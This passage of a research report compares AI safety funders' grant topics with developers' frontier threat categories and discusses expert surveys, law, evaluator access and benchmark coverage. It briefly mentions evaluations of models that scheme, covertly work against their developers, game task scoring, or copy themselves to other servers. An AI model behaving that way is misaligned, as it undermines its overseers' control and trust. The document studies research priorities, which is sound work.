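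The rest of the difference comes from scope, and the international report's narrow scope weakens it as a baseline. The previous edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition deliberately covers only risks that "arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". Developers use much the same test to choose their frameworks' categories, so a comparison with this report partly assumes that they chose correctly. The report also isn't fully separate from the funders or developers. The UK's AI Security Institute provided part of its secretariat, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among its industry reviewers, although the writers had full discretion over the content.

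The repository has the opposite weakness, because an even spread treats every subdomain as equally serious. A survey of experts offers a way to weight them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 risks and choose the three that worried them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts chose. If every expert used all three choices, that is about 9% of all choices, and the Fund's strict share is about five times as high.

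Concentration of power came second, at 23.5%, but it appears in none of the eleven titles. The experts put its mean severity at 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks, and its chance of causing a catastrophe within five years at 18%, compared with 21%. Those gaps are too small to explain why weapons and cyberattacks received five grants and concentration of power received none. A better explanation is that a laboratory can test a model's hacking ability in a few months but has no obvious way to test for concentration of power.

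Experts' answers differ when they are asked about research instead of harm. *Expert Survey* (2025) scored research approaches by multiplying importance by tractability, and six of the ten highest-scoring approaches were ways of improving dangerous-capability evaluations. The Fund's grants look like ordinary good practice against that baseline. But the respondents had presumably read the same frameworks as everyone else in the field, so their agreement is weak evidence that the emphasis is correct.

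The choice of baseline makes little difference to the result for the Fund's multi-agent grants. Multi-agent risks appear in only 7% of the documents in the repository. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found them among the least covered subdomains in more than 950 governance documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found few mentions of them in American federal documents, and the international report doesn't list them as a separate risk. Two grants out of eleven is a small number, but it is well above what we would expect from any of these sources, and multi-agent risks lie outside the developers' common categories.

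All of these ratios depend on how someone sorted the items. Slattery and colleagues warn that they have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way they did. CSET compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing one of the models to classify the rest. A serious study of grants would need a similar check, with at least two people coding the same titles separately and reporting how often they agreed.

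### Overlap at one date and convergence

The measures above give the overlap at one date. Convergence is harder to measure because F, D or the coder's categories may have changed between the dates compared.

The developers' threat categories are the best documented part of the comparison. In August 2024, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by March 2025 it covered twelve companies. Some differences between the two editions may come from the nine added companies, so a fair comparison would follow the original three throughout. Autonomous replication was one of the typical thresholds in 2024, but by December 2025 METR counted it among the dangers that only some frameworks cover. If a funder had asked for replication tests throughout, its overlap with the developers would have fallen even though its request stayed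 the same.

A score can also stay the same when the threat categories change. Between 2025 and 2026, misaligned AI replaced cyberattack among the three threats in Anthropic's framework, but the company's 2024 call has a containment of 1 and a Jaccard index of 3/6 against both versions.

Dated evidence about funders is much thinner. Britain's AI Security Institute is the most promising case, because it ran several programmes in quick succession. If the third common category is broadened to "automated AI research or loss of control", the institute's bounty and systemic grants of autumn 2024 together gave a central place to that category alone. The Challenge Fund of March 2025 gave one to cyberattack as well. Containment therefore rose from 1/3 to 2/3, just after the institute changed its name and remit. But these programmes had different purposes, and the institute's largest, the Alignment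 Project, concentrates on loss of control alone. Whether the institute has converged on the developers' categories depends on which programmes are counted.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Safety Fund has made two rounds of grants. The second has a full list of titles. The April 2024 announcement of the first only promised to name the recipients later, and the two biology benchmarks known to have come from that period are too few to calculate what share of grants fall within the developers' threat categories. Even with a complete list, the two rounds would be hard to compare, because only the second was an open competition.

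The baselines also change over time. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the repository grew from 43 source documents and about 770 risks in August 2024 to 74 documents and over 1,700 risks by version 4. Anyone who codes grants from different years should therefore use one version for all of them. The subdomain numbers also need checking, because the definitions in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* list cyberattacks and fraud in the opposite order from the paper.

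The international report could mislead a careless reader more seriously, because its coverage changed between editions. Slattery and colleagues found that the 2025 edition covered 11 of the repository's subdomains, one of which was weapons and cyberattacks. The 2026 edition covers roughly seven subdomains. If the AI Safety Fund had made the same eleven grants in both years, its strict share would have been five times the expected level when measured against the 2025 edition, but only about three times when measured against the 2026 edition.

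## Why the funders' and developers' lists match

Funders that pay mainly for tests favour the developers' categories. The third premise is that funders steer evaluators, who would have studied something else without the funders' calls. Four other explanations also fit the matching lists, and several could be true at once. They differ in what other evidence we should expect to find.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
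|---|---|
| Money redirects researchers | Applicants worked on other subjects before the call, while similar people who didn't apply carried on as before |
| Law fixes the categories | Lists change soon after a law appears and follow its wording, and funders outside the law's reach don't change |
| Funders and developers drew on the same early work | The lists already matched in 2023, and they share odd details as well as obvious dangers |
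| Evaluators go where developers give access and use results | Groups that take no money from developers still work on the developers' categories, if they need access |
| Each party judged severity independently | Lists agree on the gravest dangers even when their writers never read one another, and differ on borderline cases |

Only the explanations about money and access are about what evaluators do. The others are about how the lists came to match, and could be true even if no evaluator ever changed topics. For example, a funder might copy a developer's list and then pay only people who had already worked on those topics for years.

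### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

The best-known estimate of what it takes to get a scientist to change research topics comes from biomedicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but the agency also sets aside money for specific topics and calls for applications. Myers looked at who applied to these calls and how far the topic was from their earlier work.

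To measure the distance, he used software that scores two documents as more alike when they share many terms, and gives rare terms more weight. He then modelled each scientist's decision to apply as

V = W(s, p, n, X, ξ) − C(s, X, ξ)

where V is the expected payoff, W the expected benefit and C the cost of entering. The benefit depends on the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work (s), the money available (p) and the expected number of competitors (n). X and ξ stand for other features of the call, which the researcher can and can't observe. With the model fitted to the data, Myers could ask how much p must rise to make up for a fall in s.

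To move a scientist one standard deviation further from past work, the NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding. A draft abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) put the cost at an extra $1 million a year and called the change "a qualitatively small difference". In an online appendix, Myers illustrates the distances with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The possible next projects, all within virology, are a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. Similarity to past work also influenced who applied much more than money did, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

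Some of this carries over to AI evaluation. Specialist knowledge takes years to build in either field, and a team that writes virology questions can't easily switch to hacking. But a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas an evaluator can usually change subject and keep the same computers. The scientists Myers studied also had their own lines of work to return to. A small non-profit that depends on one grant after another may have to choose between a cyber evaluation and no evaluation, and would presumably switch for much less than a fourfold increase.

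The calls differ too. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency had no active grants. Scientists tend to like these areas less. The AI funders mostly asked for work that many researchers already wanted to do, so they could attract applicants cheaply, but fewer of them would have had to change subject.

A funder like the AI Safety Fund therefore looks unlikely to steer research on a large scale. Its largest grants were $600,000 and lasted at most a year, and it scored applicants partly on their record in the subject. Apollo Research, one of the eleven recipients in 2025, was already known for studying deceptive models when it won money to build monitors for scheming agents. The estimate is less informative about new entrants with no established subject, the groups the third premise is mostly about.

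*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) suggests that a funding call can influence people who never receive the money. It examined 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. It compared winners, rejected applicants, and similar scientists in the same fields who hadn't applied, measuring how closely each person's published work resembled the call's text before and after the call.

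Over the following five years, applicants moved towards the call's topic by 12.3% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants did. The figure for rejected applicants was 11.6%, and they did not differ significantly from the winners. Mancuso and Broström think that preparing an application gives people ideas and contacts that they later use with other funding. They found no sign that applicants had begun moving before the call, but some may have already decided to change subject and applied for that reason. The evidence on winners is mixed, since Myers found that they published closer to the call than rejected applicants did for a few years, before the effect faded.

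If AI researchers behave like the Swedish scientists, calls for proposals influence more people than the grants do. The AI Safety Fund made eleven awards from over 100 proposals, so about nine in ten applicants spent time on its topics without winning anything. Each of them would shift their research only slightly toward those topics. Comparing only winners with losers would miss the shift, because both groups would have moved.

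### Shared reading and imitation

The lists were already similar in 2023, before most of the money arrived. In May of that year, Shevlane and colleagues named nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-term planning, AI development, situational awareness, and self-proliferation. The authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics and people from non-profits, so some of the developers helped write a paper that they and the funders later read.

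The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, a discussion paper it published beforehand, covered weapons, cyberattack, disinformation and loss of control. In the summit's declaration, 28 countries and the EU singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Anthropic published its framework in September, the AI Safety Fund began in October, Open Philanthropy called for agent benchmarks in November, and OpenAI's first framework followed in December. All of this happened within about seven months.

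Similar timing is weak evidence that the lists share a source, because everyone was also reacting to the same new models. An unusual item that appears on several lists is stronger evidence. Scholars look for copied mistakes to tell whether one medieval manuscript descends from another, since two scribes can easily agree on the correct text without having seen each other's work. Self-replication is somewhat like a copied mistake. It was on the 2023 list, then in the early frameworks, and the British institute still gave it as a leading example in its autumn 2024 bounty. Independent groups might all think of biological weapons, but they would be less likely to all think of a model copying itself to other servers.

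But shared reading doesn't explain what the lists left out. The British discussion paper also covered bias and labour market disruption, and Shevlane and colleagues listed political strategy, but none of these became a common framework category. Developers and funders started from broader lists and dropped many of the same items, so something besides shared reading must have guided the selection.

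"The Iron Cage Revisited", a 1983 article by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, distinguishes three pressures that lead organisations to resemble one another, and there is an example of each in this case.

- Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that an organisation depends on. OpenAI's governance framework covers harmful manipulation because European rules do.
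- Mimetic pressure is the tendency to copy a respected example when nobody is sure what to do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, which was the first.
- Normative pressure comes from a profession, whose members have similar training and move in the same networks. The British bounty's reading list is an example, since people entering the field could pick up its threat models as part of learning the job.

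The shared list could be right or wrong under any of the three explanations. If imitation explains the match, others should follow when the leader changes its list. Anthropic removed cyberattack from its list in February 2026, but Google kept its cyber threshold when it revised its framework in April, and OpenAI has kept its own. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but Anthropic's two closest rivals have not copied its change to the threat categories so far.

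### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now list categories of severe AI risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published on 10 July 2025, lists CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks that companies must always assess. Companies should also look for other systemic risks.

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, has a narrower definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human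 oversight.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either by a CBRN weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

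| Danger | EU Code | California | New York, as passed in June 2025 | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | yes | yes | yes | three risk tiers |
| Cyberattack | yes | if the model acts without meaningful oversight | if the model's own act would be a crime | three risk tiers |
| Loss of control | yes | yes | through crimes by the model | three risk tiers, partly exploratory |
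| Harmful manipulation | yes | no | no | no tiers |

Matching headings can cover different threat models. The developers' cyber thresholds mostly concern people who use a model to attack someone. California's cyber clause concerns a model that attacks without meaningful human oversight, so it might not cover a criminal gang that directs the model at every step.

Law cannot be the original cause, because Anthropic published its framework almost two years before the EU Code. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Lawmakers took categories from the companies, which now cite the law, so the statutes are not independent confirmation that these are the right dangers.

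The law also hasn't stopped companies from changing their own lists. Anthropic dropped cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy on 24 February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect, even though the law's definition includes both cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could do this because it meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and the law fixes the categories only there. OpenAI splits its commitments in the same way.

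The law's effect on funders is clearest in the European Commission's tender, whose first four lots repeat the Code's four risks. The law can't explain the American and British calls of 2023 and 2024, which came before any of these rules.

### Access and the use of results

Whoever funds the work, an evaluator may choose a subject because a developer will give access to its systems for testing on that subject and act on the results. OpenAI's arrangements with outside groups provide the most detailed evidence on this.

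In September 2026 OpenAI published a document on what it wanted outside assessors to do. The document named four areas (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), including the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risks of an activity are under control, and its safeguards, such as whether they stop a model from giving extra help with cyber and biological attacks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and OpenAI's descriptions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the four assessors OpenAI announced in November have narrower subjects.

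| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | what happens inside a model during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and reward; a further assessment of its monitors is planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
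| Transluce | how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) | six weeks from early December; no public results on internal-only models |

All four subjects fall under loss of control. None of the groups is meant to study weapons, discrimination or the effects of chatbots on children, and in this first phase none covers the cyber and biological safeguards that OpenAI named in September. OpenAI's earlier outside tests were broader but stayed within the usual categories. For GPT-5, they covered autonomy, scheming and deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, although OpenAI says it leaves the methods to the outside teams.

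Transluce is the most useful case for separating the effect of access from that of money. It accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Its research interests include child safety and manipulation as well as rogue agents, but the access it got is for reviewing alignment tests. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. So a group can end up working on a developer's priorities without being paid to. Transluce may have wanted this project, and Apollo and METR are working on what they have always worked on. OpenAI chose four groups that already suited its needs, and choosing groups this way can produce a close match without changing any group's priorities.

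Narrow access also affects whether assessors can find dangers that the company hasn't listed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replies in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

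Access explains less about work on released models, because anyone with an account can submit pairs of CVs with different names or ask a chatbot the questions a lonely teenager might ask. The breadth of Britain's systemic grants is consistent with this. But no developer has promised to act on the results of such work. A cyber score can affect when OpenAI releases a model, while a bias score has no effect under any framework that has thresholds. An evaluator who wants to influence a release therefore has a reason to prefer cyber, even if both subjects pay the same.

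### Severity judged independently

The lists may also match because biological weapons and cyberattacks are among the gravest dangers, and both funders and developers recognized this. Britain's public register of national risks has included pandemics and electronic attacks since it began in 2008, before AI safety evaluations existed. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed also chose weapons and cyberattacks more often than any other risk, although most of them have probably read the developers' frameworks.

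Independent judgement should produce disagreement about the less obvious cases, and there is plenty of it. The American centre at NIST leaves out loss of control. Anthropic removed cyberattack from its policy in the same year that OpenAI rated a model Critical for it. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may now think cyber risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. They also note that Anthropic's old policy never made cyber operations a formal category, only a capability under "active assessment".

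Funders and developers would probably both list biological weapons whether they had read the same sources or judged the risk independently, so their agreement on that category doesn't show which explanation is right. A category on which they have changed their minds is more informative.

### The case of manipulation

The 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues included manipulation, and OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, CBRN and autonomy. OpenAI also tested its models for persuasion and rated GPT-4o "medium" in August 2024. Shared reading explains this first stage well.

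On 15 April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of threat categories, because a danger now had to meet five criteria to stay on it. The company moved persuasion to its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political use and its investigations of misuse (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Three months later the EU Code made harmful manipulation one of its four risks, and on 22 September Google DeepMind added a threshold for it. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) credit the company's own research on how generative AI manipulates people, and don't mention the Code.

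Then on 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its duties under the Californian and European rules. The framework again includes manipulation, which only the European rules require. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the framework's other three risks, but its work on manipulation is still at an early stage, and it calls its approach exploratory. Its own Preparedness Framework still leaves manipulation out.

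The law is by far the best explanation for OpenAI's last step. OpenAI brought the category back in a document about legal duties, under the Code's heading, about two months before the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI's earlier decision to drop persuasion looks like its own judgement, because nobody else had dropped it and no rule required the change. Google's decision is harder to explain. It came ten weeks after the Code appeared, which fits the legal explanation, but Google had already been studying the subject. The research may have made a threshold possible, and the Code may have given Google a reason to publish one.

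Money and access explain little of the match. No funder could have paid OpenAI to drop persuasion or Google to add it. Anthropic's 2024 call offered money for tests of social manipulation, but neither Anthropic's later policy nor OpenAI's revised list adopted the category. The European tender does pay outsiders to study manipulation, but that funding came after the law.

OpenAI has no tiers partly because, it argues, monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks, such as influence operations, better than tests before release. That is plausible, because the harm from an influence operation depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches, and testing the model alone can't measure either. But Google set a threshold, which it calls exploratory, and promised more work on measuring the risk. So a company can put manipulation on its main list before it has settled how to test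 for it.

### The data that would decide the matter

The public record shows which lists came first, but it can't show what evaluators would have done without a funding call. The most useful evidence for that is in the funders' files.

Rejected proposals would show how much the funder narrowed the field. If the rejected applications to a fairly open call covered a much wider range of threats than the winning ones, the reviewers did the narrowing. If they were just as concentrated on biology and cyberattack, the narrowing happened earlier, in the wording of the call or in the applicants' interests. Successive drafts of a proposal would also help, because both Open Philanthropy and the British institute talked to applicants during revision.

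Applicants' earlier work is mostly public and would be the easiest evidence to collect. Someone could copy the Swedish study's design and score each applicant's papers against the call for several years before and after it. They would need to do the same for similar researchers who never applied, since rejected applicants may have shifted their work as much as winners did. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need 2 × 2.8² / 0.123² people in each, or about 1,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as the Swedish one. Following the same people over time would reduce that number, but no AI safety call has had anything like enough winners. A study would have to pool many calls or look for the larger shifts that new entrants might make.

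Sudden changes to a list are another way to test for steering. The British institute dropped bias from its list in February 2025 for political reasons unrelated to what evaluators wanted. Researchers who had worked on bias and hoped for the institute's funding then had to find another funder, change subject or stop. If many of them were working on cyber or control projects a year later, that would be good evidence of steering. Anthropic's removal of cyberattack from its list allows a similar check on the groups that test its models.

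The best evidence about access would be a record of the requests that developers refused. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. One six-week pilot will provide only limited evidence, but if the other assessors published the same kind of record, readers could compare what evaluators asked to examine with what developers allowed.

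## Which harms have evaluators and which do not

The fourth premise is that harms outside the developers' lists lack evaluators. Several teams have counted or surveyed evaluations by subject. Two of their findings differ but can both be right, because they cover different kinds of evaluation. One team found tens of thousands of public test questions about bias and almost none about weapons or cyberattacks. Another reported that outside testers with inside access to the companies concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

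### Four meanings of "no evaluator"

The phrase "no evaluator" can also describe four different situations:

- Nobody studies the harm.
- People study it, but no funder has set money aside for it.
- People study it, but they can't get the data they need.
- Nobody knows a valid way to test for it.

Biased CV screening is an unstudied harm if nobody has ever run the paired-CV test on a hiring model. If a doctoral student runs the test one summer and no grant pays to repeat it on newer models, the harm has had an evaluator but no dedicated funding. If employers refuse to disclose which model they use and what instructions they give it, researchers can test models but not the system that rejects people. If recruiters often overrule the model's rankings, researchers could have plenty of data and still not know whether a poor test result means that fewer people from one group get jobs.

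Scott Frickel and collaborators, who study how research agendas form, call work that nobody has done "undone science". *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, an article on civil society's role in technology policy, gives the example of rare diseases, which mainstream medicine neglected until patients' associations drew attention to them. The article lists low profit and high cost among the reasons research doesn't happen.

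The term covers slightly more than topics nobody studies. *Symposium*, an article on ignorance in reproductive medicine, quotes a definition that also includes research that campaigners find "significantly underfunded". On either definition, somebody outside the profession has to have asked for the work, so a harm that no group has complained about wouldn't count.

A funder's priority list can explain only some of these situations. It could explain why a harm goes unstudied or why research on it is short of money, but not why a company keeps its electricity figures secret. It explains at most a small part of why nobody has found a good test.

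### What developers and outsiders report about social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the fullest count of evaluations outside the developers' usual categories in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They examined 186 developer reports published at model release and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored the reporting from 0 to 3 on each of seven dimensions of social impact, where 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague remark, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

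Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. A regression found this gap on all seven dimensions, but the two averages aren't quite comparable. A developer's report gets a 0 for every dimension it leaves out, while an outside study seems to be scored only on the dimensions it covers. A company that published only an excellent bias evaluation would average 3/7, or 0.43. Outside papers also had to be peer-reviewed, while the developers' material included blog posts and press releases. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not whether the evaluation was sound.

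The counts for each dimension are more useful here. The middle column gives the share of release reports that at least mention the subject. The last column counts one result for each model tested, so a study of ten models counts ten times.

| Dimension | Developers' release reports that mention it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
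| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 8% | 0 |

This table contradicts the simplest version of the fourth premise. Few of the developers' lists include discrimination, yet outsiders have produced hundreds of results on bias and on models that work worse for some groups than for others. The counts don't measure what share of all evaluation these results make up, because Reuel and colleagues searched for studies of each dimension. They left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute because these concern other subjects, such as biosecurity.

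Half of the third-party results concern sensitive content, which developers also report on more than anything else. The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave two reasons, neither related to who funds evaluators. Companies fear being embarrassed by a model that produces hateful text, and sensitive content is easier to define and measure than most social harms.

The working conditions of data workers and moderators are the clearest gap. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mention them, and no third party had evaluated them for any model. Researchers do study these workers, and the paper cites a 2023 study of the psychological effects of moderation. But to compare the labour behind two models, an outsider needs to know how many people each company used, in which countries and for which tasks, and only the developers can supply that. The main obstacle is therefore missing data,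 so this harm is not quite undone science, although interviewees also complained of missing methods and a lack of attention.

The same obstacle affects evaluations of environmental impact to a lesser degree. Outsiders have produced 154 results, but a model's emissions depend partly on where its data centres are, and one interviewee said that some providers of computing power won't reveal even a data centre's postal code.

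Developers' reporting on bias and the environment has also declined. Meta gave detailed bias evaluations for its early models, including the first two versions of Llama, but only vague mentions for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Averaging the quarterly scores by year, with each quarter weighted by its number of models, gives this picture:

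| Release year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

These averages mix different companies in different years, so part of the change comes from who was releasing models. The bias score also recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study, though for only 11 models.

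The decline is weak evidence that money for catastrophic risks pushed other subjects out. Reuel and colleagues place the significant fall in environmental reporting after the third quarter of 2023, when the AI Safety Fund began and Open Philanthropy made its first call for benchmarks, but the average had already fallen from 1.7 to about 0.6 by then. Developers also write these reports themselves, without grants, so outside funding could have affected them only indirectly, for instance by drawing away staff.

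In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers, whose answers point to other causes. One said that in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad. A third said bias depends so much on context that no evaluations existed for it. That seems to conflict with the 465 results, though the interviewee may have had a low opinion of them. According to one interviewee, companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulator. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are. But the answers are consistent with the British institute's decision to drop bias in the same year, since political pressure could have influenced both companies and governments.

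A developer's framework is a poor guide to what the developer reports. Only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination in their frameworks. Cohere's six models averaged 1.83 for bias, among the best scores of any large developer, while NVIDIA's two models scored 0. Google's models averaged 2.0, though its framework doesn't cover discrimination.

### What the general benchmarks test

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted how many questions in well-known benchmarks test each of 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. The corpus had 194,955 questions, too many to read, so the team used a language model to sort them. They first checked its answers against experts' labels for 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

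On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The shares across all categories add up to more than 100% because one question can fall into several. Bias had 56,249 questions, offensive cyber capabilities had 31, and CBRN capabilities had 17. Evading human oversight, self-replication and automated AI research had none.

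These figures come from only six benchmarks, so they don't establish that the harms on the developers' lists are the ones without evaluators, which would reverse the fourth premise. Four of the benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects that supplied 59% of the total. The other two are BBQ, which tests for bias, and TruthfulQA, which tries to elicit common misconceptions. None of the six was designed to test whether a model can copy itself to another server. The zeros apply only to these benchmarks, not to specialised tests of dangerous capabilities.

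The choice of corpus made a large difference. Prandi and colleagues began with 23 benchmarks that five leading developers reported using. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported using one of these, SecureBio, but it was not among the final six. Adding the 322 questions from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test could have raised the CBRN count from 17 to 339. The hacking benchmark Cybench and the British institute's bounty for self-replication tests also came before the study.

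Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised tests from groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They object that these tests are often confidential, so the public and regulators can't rely on them as evidence. That is a reasonable complaint about accountability, but it doesn't mean that nobody tests for the danger.

Specialised public benchmarks also exist for some of the other categories with no questions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates how well benchmarks for AI agents cover each type of risk. It rates coverage of multi-agent risks as high and of autonomy and control as moderate to high. Only risks from an agent's environment and wider ecosystem are rated low. Prandi and colleagues, by contrast, found no questions on models that collude or come into conflict with one another. The ratings are broad labels, not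 counts, and the two papers are nine months apart, so some of the difference may be new work.

Large counts can also be misleading. More than four-fifths of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, where a wrong answer to an exam question counts as a hallucination even if it only reflects a gap in the model's knowledge. Prandi and colleagues assigned 88% of the corpus to harmful manipulation, the largest share for any of the EU's four systemic risks, because they treated hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

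Bias evaluations have a different weakness. BBQ supplied 96% of the bias questions, and it covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view. Even when a harm has tens of thousands of test questions, they can still depend on one small team's judgement of what counts as that harm.

### Whether a test measures the harm

Counting benchmarks does not show whether they work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, on subjects from toxic language and privacy to resistance to misuse, and found weaknesses in most.

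Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by how much people already knew about the risk. Of these, 170 (81%) test for problems that researchers already understand, such as stereotypes or a fixed set of prompts for getting round safeguards. Another 33 test for new forms of problems that researchers expect but don't fully understand. Five cover problems that are well documented in other fields but usually missing from safety testing. Only two are open-ended enough to reveal something nobody had anticipated. Yu and colleagues did not sort the benchmarks by harm, so their review doesn't show how many concern bias and how many concern cyberattacks. Their findings suggest that a harm nobody has named yet is unlikely to appear in a benchmark, regardless of who funds it.

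The design of the tests limits what they show about known harms too:

- 79% of the benchmarks rely on pass or fail rates, which treat a mild insult and a recipe for poison as equal failures unless someone adds weights.
- 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinction.
- 68% test single exchanges, though many harms develop over a long conversation.
- 34% state which risks they leave out, so readers usually can't tell from a benchmark what its gaps are.

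To show what a better test could look like, Yu and colleagues built one about American teenagers asking chatbots for mental health advice, a subject that OpenAI's grants cover but the safety frameworks don't. The prompts include open disclosures, hints, role-play and longer conversations. A language model graded the responses on a scale that psychologists designed for therapists who treat young people, and its grades matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled responses.

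A model's score alone isn't enough to estimate its potential harm. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of the "good" standard in 12.5% of responses. But the estimated monthly burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers in the data and Claude 3%. Yu and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, since they had to assume how often teenagers have such conversations. OpenAI could replace some of those assumptions with figures from its own records. The lack of a valid test for harms like this one is therefore partly due to a lack of data.

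### Who gets inside access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluators who get non-public information from developers, a group the other studies mostly miss. They usually test what a model can do and, increasingly, how it tends to behave. They mostly cover biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception-related risks. Evaluators without this access, such as academics and customers, cover a much wider range.

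This is the best available evidence for the fourth premise, although it isn't a count. Brundage and colleagues cite published work where it exists and otherwise rely on their own experience. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the field well, but mainly as evaluators. OpenAI's four embedded assessments fit the pattern they describe.

Automated AI research is missing from the list of predominant subjects, even though it is one of the three threats that developers' frameworks cover most often. Outside teams have tested it indirectly, for example in the autonomy tests of GPT-5. Evidently, a threat can be on the developers' lists and still not attract many outside evaluators with inside access.

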